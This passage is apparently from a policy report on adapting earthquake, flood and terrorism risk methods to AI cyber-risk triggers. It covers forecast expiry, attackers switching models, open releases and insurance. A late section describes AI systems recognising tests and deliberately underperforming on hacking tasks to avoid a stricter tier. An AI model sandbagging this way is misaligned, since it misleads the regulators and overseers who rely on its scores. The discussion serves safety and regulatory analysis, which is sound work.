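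For 2017, USGS lowered its estimates to reflect the quieter year. In *The Performance of the USGS's 2017 One-Year Seismic Hazard Forecast*, Brooks, Stein and colleagues (2018), from Northwestern University and USGS, compared the new forecast with the shaking that residents reported online. They found that the forecast had predicted too much shaking around Oklahoma and too little in Montana and Delaware, where there were unexpected earthquakes. Overall, it performed only slightly worse than the 2016 forecast.

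Extrapolating the growth would have given a much worse forecast. Oklahoma had about 2,500 earthquakes of magnitude 2.7 or more in 2014 and 4,000 in 2015. The same proportional increase would have given 6,400 in 2016, but there were about 2,500, possibly because low oil prices and new regulations had reduced injection.

Yearly revision can also make estimates look more precise than they are. In *2018 one‐year seismic hazard forecast for the central and eastern United States*, Petersen, Mueller and colleagues (2018) caution that uncertainty in the inputs obscures the finer differences between the three forecasts. A regulator who adjusted AI triggers every year could similarly react to noise.

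The one-year forecasts stayed out of building codes because buildings last much longer than a year. An owner can't cheaply strengthen a building's frame when injection starts nearby, and gains little from the stronger frame after injection stops. In 2016 code committees were still debating whether to include induced earthquakes at all.

For AI, whether a one-year forecast is long enough depends on how the developer releases the model. A one-year estimate may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because it can add safeguards or withdraw the model the next year. A company that publishes a model for download can't withdraw it, so its estimate should cover the whole period in which people might use the model, including years when they will have better tools to use with it.

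### The dispute over floods

Flood engineers have argued about whether to abandon stationarity altogether. Stationarity is the assumption that natural systems vary within an unchanging range. Designers of dams and drains, which last for decades, traditionally relied on it when they used past floods to estimate how likely future ones were. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) argued that climate change had made the assumption untenable.

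Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards*, replied that stationarity is "immortal". They argued that even a model with a changing rate is uncertain, so it needs a random part whose statistical behaviour stays constant. They also warned that adding change to a model unnecessarily can make its predictions worse. It would have done so in Oklahoma in 2016.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, recommended asking whether a change can be predicted from a known cause rather than treated as random variation. They thought that future changes usually can't be predicted this way. When they can't, the two would use a stationary model with a range wide enough to cover all the sources of variation. If a known cause such as urban growth has already altered the floods, they would adjust the old records to represent future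 conditions.

If new roads and roofs make every storm produce 30% more runoff, an engineer can increase past flood flows by 30% before calculating how often a flood will overtop a bridge. SaferAI's uplift factors make a similar adjustment for cyberattacks, but SaferAI has to ask experts how much AI helps attackers, whereas the engineer can measure the effect of new roads.

Both sides are partly right about AI. An estimate based on attacks from 2023 is out of date, as Milly and colleagues would expect. But nobody has a formula that reliably predicts the rate of AI-enabled attacks in 2030, so assuming smooth growth could be as misleading as assuming a constant rate. Adjusting old records to present conditions and forecasting only a short way ahead limits both errors.

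### How fast the AI hazard is moving

A cyber risk estimate can fall behind AI's capabilities within a year. SaferAI's estimates covered the best AI of late 2025, but by 1 September 2026 OpenAI had decided that its Astra model had reached the company's top threshold for cyberattacks. That decision is evidence about capability and doesn't show how fast the rate of real attacks is rising.

Jackson and colleagues observe that methods of attack and defence also change from month to month. They warn that a model of one typical attack might not cover a year's threats, let alone several years'.

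The rate of real attacks is harder to track. The phishing counts in the section on estimating harm roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, growing by about a third a year on average. That is much slower than doubling, but ordinary phishing may be a poor guide to rarer and more serious attacks.

Existing records also make it hard to isolate AI's effect. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. As attackers come to use AI routinely, analysts will find it harder to learn how often attacks would succeed without it. They may have to run experiments with volunteers to measure the difference AI makes.

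A count of all attacks doesn't show whether billion-dollar ones are becoming more common, so analysts have to track the two separately. Breaches could multiply while the largest losses stayed rare, or the largest attacks could become more common while the total number fell. Something like the second happened with earthquakes in Oklahoma in 2016. Their number fell, but their total seismic moment, a measure of their combined size, rose because three were of magnitude 5 or more.

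If criminals mostly use cheaper or older models, tests of the leading models may give some warning of what criminals will be able to do later. But regulators can't count on a long delay, because criminals might steal a leading model or get around its safeguards.

### Expiry dates and revision

An AI risk estimate could expire, as a one-year earthquake forecast does. How long it should last depends on how close the rate is to the limit and how fast it is growing:

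years until the rate reaches the limit = ln(limit / current rate) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If the rate is now 0.4% a year and doubles every year, it will reach the limit of 1% a year in about 16 months. If it grew by a third each year, like the phishing counts, it would take a little over three years.

A rule with expiry dates must also specify what happens if nobody renews the estimate. If the old trigger stays in force, a company that benefits from it has a reason to delay renewal. If every model moves into the stricter tier, companies have a reason to pay for a new estimate, but an understaffed regulator could hold up harmless models.

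The acceptable probability can stay the same when the estimates change. American engineers still aim for a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, even as the USGS revises the maps they use. Legislators could likewise set a probability in law and let an agency revise the triggers. But if the agency lowered a trigger, a company halfway through developing a model could suddenly need a new set of safeguards.

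Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues generally agreed that risk models should not be updated on a fixed schedule alone. They thought updates should be prompted by new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign or proof that an important assumption was wrong. A fixed schedule gives companies more warning, but relying on it alone could make updates too slow when AI is changing quickly and waste money when it isn't.

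Analysts have to list their assumptions to know when one has failed. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the evidence and confidence behind each number in a risk model, then watching incident databases, threat reports and records of how people use AI systems. For example, if an estimate assumed that criminals couldn't afford to run an AI agent for hours, a sharp fall in the price of computing would be a reason to revisit it.

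Revising the estimates also takes people and time. SaferAI needed eight weeks to assess one ransomware scenario with human experts, so assessing all nine of its cyber scenarios one after another would take more than 16 months. By then, the earliest results would be out of date. Workshop participants worried that the field had too few resources to keep up. Simulated experts are faster, but regulators would need reason to trust their estimates before relying on them.

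A regulator could combine the two approaches by reviewing every estimate once a year and sooner after certain events. If the regulator published the list of events in advance, companies would know what could cause a sudden change, though not when it would happen.

### Forecasts that depend on capability

Analysts can also estimate the risk from a capability before any model has it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked experts how likely a deadly epidemic would be if language models matched a team of virologists. Such an estimate can be ready when a model gains the capability, without anyone having to predict when that will happen.

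Suppose an agency estimated in advance that the chance of a billion-dollar attack would be 0.5% a year once models could compromise weakly defended networks, and 1% a year once they could compromise well-protected ones. It could switch to the higher figure as soon as tests showed that a model could compromise well-protected networks. Companies could also read both figures beforehand and prepare the safeguards that each would require.

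A conditional forecast holds only if everything else in the estimate stays roughly the same. A 1% estimate might assume that each attack costs thousands of dollars in computing, or that companies take a month to fix a known flaw. The rate could rise without any new capability if attacks become much cheaper, or fall if companies fix flaws within a day. Conditional forecasts therefore also need expiry dates, although they may last longer than forecasts that assume today's AI.

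The forecasts also have to cover capabilities beyond those of current models. Once a model has completed every task on a benchmark, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a better one, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a growing problem. For a hacking test, the next level might be a network with people defending it, and experts would ideally estimate the risk at that level before a model reaches it.

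### Margins for growth

A regulator that wants to leave a trigger unchanged for several years can set it low enough to allow for expected growth. If the limit is 1% a year and the rate doubles every year, today's rate must be no higher than 0.5% to stay within the limit for one year, or 0.25% for two. Companies get a stable rule but face stricter safeguards at the start.

The margin soon becomes impractical. Five years of annual doubling requires a factor of 32, which would limit today's rate to about 0.03% a year. In the worked example, the rate was 0.4% even without AI, so no test score could satisfy the rule. Five years of annual tripling would require a factor of 243. If growth then stopped, as it did in Oklahoma, companies would have spent years guarding against attacks that never became more common.

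Margins therefore make more sense with short expiry dates. An estimate that expires after one year needs only enough margin for one year's growth. Regulators should keep this margin separate from any allowance for errors in today's estimate, because the two multiply. For example, if the starting rate could be twice the estimate and could then double within the year, the two allowances together require a factor of four.

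### Continuous re-estimation

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose updating the risk estimate each time an AI system interacts with its users or surroundings. Their method monitors one deployed system from the outside. They assume that risk comes from the system's data, hardware and model, and give each its own risk rating and limit.

At each step, the monitoring software predicts what the system will do, then measures how unexpected the actual result was as −ln(p), where p is the probability it had given to that result. It then estimates which component might be responsible and, if a rating is over its limit, changes how the system uses that component. The software also uses each result to improve its later predictions.

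Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an AI assistant that gives doctors information about medicines. The monitor assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant replies confidently without citing a source. That reply had a 4% probability, so it scores 3.2, above the example's threshold of 2.5 for further investigation. From patterns in earlier cases, the software calculates a 97.7% probability that the data component is in a high-risk state, above the 30% limit. It disconnects an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. The predicted probability of a high-risk state then falls to about 2%.

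All the figures in this example are invented, and nobody has yet tested the method on a large AI system. Banerjee and Raju prove mathematically that it would work, but only under demanding conditions. Some of the proofs about learning assume a stationary environment, which they acknowledge is an idealisation for long-running systems. The method also assumes that the risk from each component changes more slowly than the system's everyday behaviour. A software update that suddenly gave a model a dangerous ability would violate that assumption.

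Another result shows that the effect of a poor starting estimate fades over time. If two monitors watch the same system from different starting estimates, and each update reduces the difference between them by at least 10%, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 50 updates. The proof assumes this convergence, which might not happen if the system's behaviour is unstable, and even monitors that agree can both be wrong.

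Even if CENTRY worked as intended, it would not estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A 97.7% rating means that one component is probably in a high-risk state, not that a catastrophe is 97.7% likely. CENTRY also monitors only one system, so it could miss an attack in which criminals used several models for different steps. It requires a way to intervene, which a developer doesn't have once someone is running a downloaded copy.

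A constantly updated rating would be awkward to use as a legal trigger. If a tier began at 30% and a system's rating moved between 29% and 31%, the required safeguards could change from hour to hour, and an inspector would struggle to establish which safeguards applied at the time of an accident. CENTRY seems more useful for adjusting safeguards within a tier. A regulator could keep the tier fixed and treat repeated high ratings as a reason to review it.

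### Harms that no scenario contains

All these methods work best when the harm is already in the risk model. If analysts know that AI helps criminals send scam emails, they can raise the estimated rate of scams as AI improves. They can't do this for a kind of harm nobody has thought of, because its rate in the calculation is zero. A margin for growth has the same limitation, because multiplying a rate of zero leaves it at zero.

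Earthquake forecasts once left out induced earthquakes. From 1980 to 2000, Oklahoma averaged about two earthquakes a year of magnitude 2.7 or more, and no growth rate fitted to that record would have predicted 4,000 in 2015. Seismologists could detect the change quickly because their instruments record shaking regardless of cause. They could then look for nearby wells and add the new source to their forecasts.

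For AI, the equivalent would be a record of serious incidents in which investigators didn't have to assign each one to an existing category. Suppose they found 20 serious incidents in a year, and three matched no scenario in the risk model. An analyst could raise the total estimated rate by three-seventeenths, or about 18%, to allow for other missing scenarios. This adjustment assumes that unfamiliar incidents are as likely to become catastrophes as familiar ones, which may be wrong. It also can't account for a disaster with no smaller incidents before it.

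A regulator could set aside part of the acceptable risk for harms that nobody has listed. With a limit of 1% a year, for example, it might cap the known scenarios at a total of 0.7%. The remaining 0.3% would be a judgement, since nobody can calculate the probability of an unknown harm. If the regulator published that figure separately, critics could at least argue that it was too small.

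## Allowing for attackers who adapt

If engineers strengthen a hospital, the chance of strong shaking at the school next door stays the same. But when an AI company strengthens its safeguards, some of the people misusing its model will switch to another company's, and the risk from that model will rise. Attackers may also read a published risk estimate and pick a method that the defenders thought unlikely. The rate of attacks therefore depends on the defences, and perhaps on the estimate itself.

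Terrorism analysts argued about this for years after the US government estimated the risk of biological attacks with methods from nuclear reactor safety.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens by risk to help the government decide what to spend on defences. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. Analysts drew an event tree, a branching diagram that runs from a group's decision to attack through to the consequences. Dozens of experts on biological weapons estimated the probability of each branch, including the terrorists' own choices of target and pathogen. Casualty estimates came from models of how diseases spread. DHS then multiplied the probabilities along each path by the harm at its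 end.

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In 2008 the Council's committee concluded that DHS should not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. The committee's central objection was that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists watch the defences and look for gaps, so an analyst should work out which attack would serve them best and derive the probability from that.

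The committee also rejected the way DHS modelled repeated attacks, because it believed that all the assumptions would change after the first attack. After September 2001, for example, airlines reinforced their cockpit doors, which made the same attack harder to repeat. The Poisson law, by contrast, assumes that one event leaves the rate of later events unchanged.

The committee also complained that DHS gave only relative risks, without the figure needed to convert them into absolute ones. A reader could learn that one pathogen was three times as dangerous as another, but not whether either was dangerous enough to worry about. The committee thought officials needed some sense of how large the absolute probabilities were, though it didn't expect precise figures.

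Parnell and colleagues, who all served on the committee, illustrated the main objection with the attacks of 11 September. Experts asked beforehand would have given low probabilities to al-Qaeda targeting the World Trade Center and to it using airliners as weapons. Multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is only partly convincing, because when thousands of plots are possible, each one should have a low probability, and the total can still be high. The method fails if analysts dismiss plots one at a time, or if they forget that terrorists search for the few plots that would work.

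Responding to drafts of the committee's work, DHS (2008) accepted most of the conclusions as practical and technically supported. It disputed four key recommendations, the charge of widespread mathematical errors, and the verdict that officials should not use the assessment. It said that the experts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. A simpler scoring method that DHS had run alongside the event tree confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This gives some reassurance about the arithmetic, but both methods could still be wrong about what terrorists will do.

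DHS also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most damage. It argued that the government's own modellers couldn't always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so terrorists were unlikely to do better. A realistic model would need data on the consequences terrorists expect, which nobody had.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

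Several American methods for protecting infrastructure used a shorter formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The factors in SaferAI's cyber estimates follow the same pattern.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula leaves out correlations between its factors. Suppose a warehouse door is left unlocked one night in ten, and a thief visits one night in ten. If the thief picks nights at random, the warehouse loses goods on one night in a hundred. If the thief finds out which nights the door is unlocked and comes only then, it loses goods on one night in ten, but the formula still gives one in a hundred. Cox added that risks calculated this way don't add up properly across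 targets, and that the scores can't be used to work out how best to divide a defence budget.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that all probabilities, whether for terrorism, natural hazards or engineered systems, depend on what the analyst currently knows. They considered expected harm a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Bennett had managed the bioterrorism assessment at DHS, and two co-authors had written a technical note supporting the department's rebuttal.

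Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with a series of invented cases. In one, experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. That always leaves the third, so the ranking will be wrong whatever order the experts choose. In another, an unsure attacker copies whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed, so any ranking comes true, even one drawn at random.

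In a third case, the attacker doesn't need to see the estimate. The attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan and cut its deaths to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from each plan to 200,000. Because B is more likely to work, a defender using an ordinary analysis predicts B and spends the whole budget defending against it.

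But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. The expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures, then change considerably:

| What the attacker can find out | All defences on A | All defences on B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

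(In the last row, an attacker who finds that both plans would work chooses A.)

Defending B is best only if the attacker can't learn anything useful. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't give a single probability for plan A, which could be zero, 30% or 40%. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here is the split. The split could lead to 60,000 more expected deaths than the best choice, but it avoids the risk of 342,000.

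### Misleading records

A long record of attacks would not necessarily solve the problem. Brown and Cox invented one with more than 2,000 attacks:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Attack B works about twice as often as attack A for each kind of attacker. A looks more dangerous in the top row only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only that row will guard against A, which could push elite attackers to B and make them more successful.

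AI regulators could make the same mistake with incident records. If attacks using one model succeeded more often than attacks using another, that might be because skilled criminals preferred the first model, perhaps because it was cheaper. To check, investigators would have to record who the attackers were as well as which model they used. Jackson and colleagues found a similar gap in companies' cyber thresholds, which often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert.

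Ezell complained in a letter that such toy examples didn't prove that other methods would work on real terrorism problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but Ezell's complaint still matters to a regulator, who has to use some method and needs to know whether the alternative works on a real case.

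The two sides also disagreed about experts. Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 research as evidence that expert predictions of what other countries, fighters and leaders will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. That judgment is too harsh on forecasters in general, since superforecasters did fairly well at predicting the laboratory trial described in the section on estimating harm, but the volunteers in that trial weren't trying to prove the forecasters wrong.

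Brown and Cox also warned against trusting high accuracy scores. Developers of a US military system for predicting political crises found they could nearly reach their target of 80% accuracy with a crude model that relied mainly on past values. The model was useless in practice because it missed every new outbreak of conflict. Accuracy scores can mislead in the same way for AI, since a forecaster who predicts no AI catastrophe each year has always been right so far.

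### What survives the objections

The objections rule out one common use of attack probabilities, which is to estimate one for each target and hold it constant while comparing defences. If attackers respond to defences, the estimate stops being valid as soon as the defender acts on it. A published ranking can fail in the same way if attackers use it to choose targets.

Analysts can meet other objections just by improving the model. They can include the thief who checks the door by estimating the chance of a visit on a night when the door is unlocked. In Brown and Cox's two-plan example, a defender who knows that the attacker can investigate plan B can calculate a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A, but one who doesn't know what the attacker can investigate has to use a range. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers might learn, but complain that the usual method leaves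 it out.

DHS was therefore right that experts can allow for an intelligent enemy, but their estimates apply only to the defences they had in mind. An analyst comparing four sets of safeguards needs four estimates of how attackers would behave. SaferAI asked its experts for new estimates at each level of AI capability, and would have to do the same for each set of safeguards.

Estimates of the total attack rate are less vulnerable to this problem than estimates for each target. When criminals switch from one AI model to another that is equally useful, the rates for both models change but the total does not.

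### Switching between models

Suppose five equally useful models each account for a fifth of a certain kind of attack, and 0.05 such attacks succeed each year on average, or 0.01 per model. One company blocks this misuse completely. If the attackers using its model give up, the total falls to 0.04 a year, a reduction of 20%. If 95% of them switch to the other four models, the total falls only to 0.0495, a reduction of 1%.

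If n is the number of models, k the number secured and s the share of blocked attackers who switch, then as long as at least one model is unsecured:

reduction in risk = (k / n) × (1 − s)

| Models secured | Nobody switches | Half switch | 95% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 40% | 4% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the first four companies together remove 4% of the risk and the fifth removes the other 96%. The fifth company did no more than the others, and its share is larger only because it acted last.

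The share who switch will depend on the crime. Someone who asks a chatbot about poisons on impulse may stop at the first refusal, while a ransomware gang with millions of dollars at stake will probably try every model it can find. Switching is also much easier than it was for the terrorists in the DHS assessment, who would have had to acquire a different pathogen, because a criminal can put the same question to five chatbots in a few minutes.

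This is a problem for tiers based on each model's yearly risk. When the first company secures its model and 95% of its attackers switch, the rate for each of the other four rises from 0.01 to about 0.0124. If the limit were 0.012, all four would exceed it even though none of them had changed. Earthquake codes don't have this problem, because strengthening one town's buildings never moves another town into a higher seismic category.

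A regulator could avoid this by basing each model's tier on the harm it would allow if attackers turned to it, regardless of its current share of misuse. All five models would then be in the same tier. Giving every company the same deadline would also help, since the early safeguards achieve little until the last ones are in place.

Companies may argue that their safeguards are pointless because attackers would just switch to another company's model. Every developer could use this excuse, as with the argument against withdrawing a single model, so the regulator has to judge the effect of a requirement on all the models together.

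### Openly released models

If one of the five models is free to download, its developer can't add safeguards to copies people already have, and those people can remove the safeguards that came with it. Securing all five is then impossible. Securing the other four would reduce the risk by only 4% if 95% of the attackers who would have used them switch to the downloadable model.

Safeguards on closed models prevent more harm when the best open (downloadable) model is weaker. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, which succeed 2% of the time with the best closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, and 1% of the time with the best open model. Securing every closed model would force the criminals onto the open one and cut successes from two a year to one. The benefit would last until somebody released an open model as good as the closed ones.

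The developer of that new open model could say that it adds nothing, because closed models can already do the same things. A comparison of capabilities would support this claim, even though successful attacks would double from one a year to two. Jackson and colleagues report that most companies' frameworks allow this kind of comparison, so the baseline can rise with each release. A fairer baseline would include only models that criminals can misuse despite their safeguards.

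An open release therefore needs a stricter trigger than a closed one with the same capabilities. The assessment before release also has to cover everything that attackers driven away from other models might do with it.

### Risk if someone tries

One way to avoid predicting attackers' choices is to estimate what would happen if they attacked. In *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) have analysts list the scenarios, then assess the consequences and the weaknesses in security, and only then estimate how likely an attack is. Analysts who stop before that last step have the risk conditional on an attempt.

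For AI, a limit of this kind might be that at most one in 1,000 attempts to make a biological weapon with a model's help succeeds. Because the limit is set per attempt, the figure doesn't change if more attackers of similar skill switch to the model. If officials need a yearly probability, they can combine this figure with a range of estimates for the number of attempts each year. With 10 to 100 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is between about 1% and 9.5%.

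The disadvantage is that an attack nobody wants to carry out counts as much as one that criminals attempt every day. A company could spend heavily on preventing the first and neglect the second. The figure can also vary because, as Brown and Cox point out, an attacker who waits for a good opportunity will succeed more often than an impatient one. The limit would therefore have to specify how much time and how many tries the attacker gets.

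### Modelling the attacker's choice

Game models calculate the attacker's choice. Cox recommends models with two levels, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the least harm. The National Research Council's committee suggested adding a third level, at which the defender responds to the attack with resources it paid for earlier, such as vaccine stocks. The committee also proposed a decision model built with ordinary commercial software, and a game model in which the consequences vary at random.

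Assume that 2% of attempts succeed with each of the five AI models, and that a fixed safety budget could cut this either to zero for one model or to 1.6% for all five. If attackers don't switch models, the two plans are equally good, because both bring the average success rate down to 1.6%. If attackers can switch freely, they still have a 2% chance of success with any of the other four models under the first plan, but only a 1.6% chance with any model under the second. A two-level calculation accounts for this switching, so it ranks the second plan higher.

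DHS's objection applies to this method, since real attackers may not know which option is best. The objection is strong for biological weapons, where an attacker can't easily predict how many people an outbreak would kill, but weaker for the choice between AI models, because an attacker can try them all and see which one helps. A regulator could reasonably assume that attackers choose their models well while allowing for mistakes in the rest of the plot.

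These models can also show when deterrence might work. In Brown and Cox's example, the attacker sometimes gives up, but only in the case where research can reveal that both plans would fail. A defender with strong defences may therefore gain by letting attackers learn about them. A company could, for example, publish evidence that skilled testers tried for months to get round its safeguards and failed. But criminals might use a public list of models in the lowest safety tier to decide where to look first, so the list should come with evidence that those models can't do much harm.

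### Fixing the attacker instead of the probability

Nuclear security uses a "design basis threat", which describes the attacker that a site must withstand. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public rules describe a well-trained group with automatic weapons and explosives, which may have help from an insider. The rules also cover vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the precise details are secret. Power plants test their guards against mock attackers. The rules don't include an estimate of how likely a real attack is, and an operator can't cut a plant's security by arguing that terrorists would prefer a different plant.

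The security levels that Google DeepMind takes from RAND already work rather like this, since each describes the kind of thief that a developer's protection should stop. For misuse, a regulator might specify five people with biology degrees, $100,000 and six months. The description should also let them use any other publicly available model, because attackers can combine models. The regulator would need to update the description as those other models improved.

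Such a rule can still include the probability that the specified attacker succeeds. If testers played this attacker 59 times without success, they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers are as good as the attackers they represent. Fifty-nine six-month exercises would be too expensive, so testers would have to try parts of an attack separately and estimate the rest.

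Specifying an attacker also requires judging likelihood. Officials who specify five people rather than 50 presumably think that a group of 50 is too rare to plan for, or that stopping it is the government's job. They could publish a rough range for how often each kind of group is likely to try an attack. Criminals would learn little from it that helped them choose a model.

### What terrorism insurers can and can't estimate

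Insurers have to price cover for attacks even though nobody knows how likely an attack is. Before September 2001, standard commercial policies covered terrorism (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Many insurers withdrew that cover after the attacks, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares very large losses.

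An insurer's price has to cover its expected claims, its running costs and the cost of holding enough money to pay a huge claim. To estimate claims, insurers rely heavily on scenarios. They might imagine a truck bomb outside a particular building, add up what they would owe on every policy nearby, and limit how much cover they sell in that area. Modelling firms use expert judgement and game theory to estimate how attackers would spread their attacks among targets.

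It is hard to infer the probability from the resulting price. If an insurer believes there is a one-in-1,000 chance a year of a $500 million loss, its expected claims are $500,000 a year. If keeping $500 million available costs 2% a year, that adds $10 million, for a total of $10.5 million. Doubling the probability of an attack would raise that total by only about 5%.

Federal support makes insurance prices reflect even less of the risk. Under the 2019 version of the Act, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, once losses across the industry exceed $200 million, and total cover stops at $100 billion a year. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, so their prices leave out much of the cost of the worst attacks. Brown and Cox argue that the Act also gives infrastructure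 owners less reason to strengthen their infrastructure, which could make it more attractive to terrorists. A similar scheme for AI could give developers less reason to prevent a disaster.

Congress was still revising the programme in autumn 2026. The Senate approved an extension on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both chambers had by then voted for seven more years but disagreed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

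The Treasury also collects data from insurers each year and has made them estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For example, officials might ask every insurer what it would have to pay if an AI-written worm shut down a large cloud provider for a week.

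This would be a useful way to estimate the size of a harm. Every insurer would answer the same question, and the total would show how many policies a single event could affect at once, which no insurer can see from its own books. But it would estimate only the loss if the attack happened, not how likely the attack is. If the worm would cost $50 billion and its yearly probability were between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected loss could be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million a year.

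It would also miss some of the harm. Snape (2026), in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*, warns that cyberterrorism and policy exclusions can leave businesses without cover even under the federal programme. Insurers asked only about their own claims would leave out those losses and most of the cost of deaths among uninsured people, so their total would be a lower bound on the damage.

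### Models that suspect a test

An AI system may itself react to being measured, by recognising a test and behaving differently during it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that in openly available models the ability to detect a test was only weakly linked to behaving differently during one. However, the study examined the change in behaviour closely in just one model and covered few large ones, so it offers limited reassurance about the most capable systems.

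With triggers based on tests, the danger is that a model scores below its real ability. In the earlier example, a model entered the stricter tier by completing 22 of 40 hacking tasks. A model that could complete 24 but deliberately failed three would score 21 and stay in the milder tier. Regulators can't fix this with a safety margin unless they know how many tasks a model might fail on purpose. They can still treat a high score as proof of a capability, since a model can't complete a task that is beyond it, without accepting a low score as proof of safety. An example safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) relies on safeguards that don't depend on measured capability. These are checks on the code that an AI agent produces and physical protections that work however capable the agent is. Developers could apply safeguards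 like these to every large new model and use test scores only to decide which models need more.

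## Checking the estimates and deciding who makes them

Researchers have tested earthquake maps far more thoroughly than anyone has tested an estimate of AI risk, and they still disagree about how good the maps are. Several maps badly understated the danger before a disaster, but a single disaster is weak evidence that a probability was wrong. AI forecasters have the same difficulty and far fewer events to test their estimates against.

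### Maps that missed a disaster

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan. Its tsunami overtopped sea walls 10 metres high, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing. The national hazard map had put the area's chance of damaging shaking within 30 years at less than 0.1%, or less than once in 30,000 years on average.

*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) traces the error to mistaken assumptions that supported one another. The mapmakers expected each section of the offshore trench to break separately, in earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8. According to a popular theory, magnitude 9 earthquakes happened only where young sea floor slides quickly under another plate, and the short record of past earthquakes seemed to confirm that Tohoku was safe from them. In 2011 five sections broke together.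 Geologists had already found traces of a huge tsunami there in the year 869, but the mapmakers had not yet used them. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it treated the absence of AI disasters so far as proof of a theory that its models can't cause one.

The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake killed more than 80,000 people in Sichuan, China. An earlier map had rated the fault a low hazard because instruments had recorded few earthquakes on it. But satellite measurements showed the ground on either side moving by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, enough to build up the strain for a magnitude 7 earthquake in 500 to 1,000 years.

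Shaking that a map rated as very unlikely could be bad luck, but it is also evidence that the map was wrong. If the Japanese map was right, the chance of such shaking at a given place within two years was at most about 1 in 15,000. Suppose someone had given the map a 90% chance of being right beforehand, and a 10% chance that the true rate was once in 1,000 years. By Bayes' rule, the shaking should have raised that person's probability for the higher rate to about 77%. This calculation is somewhat unfair to the map because critics chose the place after the disaster.

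Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, argue that society should abandon Cornell's method because it has "never been validated by objective testing". They say earthquakes cluster in ways the Poisson law leaves out. They also object that a count of past earthquakes gives a frequency, which shows the probability of future ones only if earthquakes come from a random process, like rolls of a die. Musson, a defender of the method, had suggested simulating thousands of possible futures, since nobody can watch one site for 100,000 years. Mulargia, Stark and Geller call this circular because the simulation assumes the random process it is supposed to confirm. Their objection to probabilities applies even more strongly to AI, where many of the rates come from experts' judgement rather than counts.

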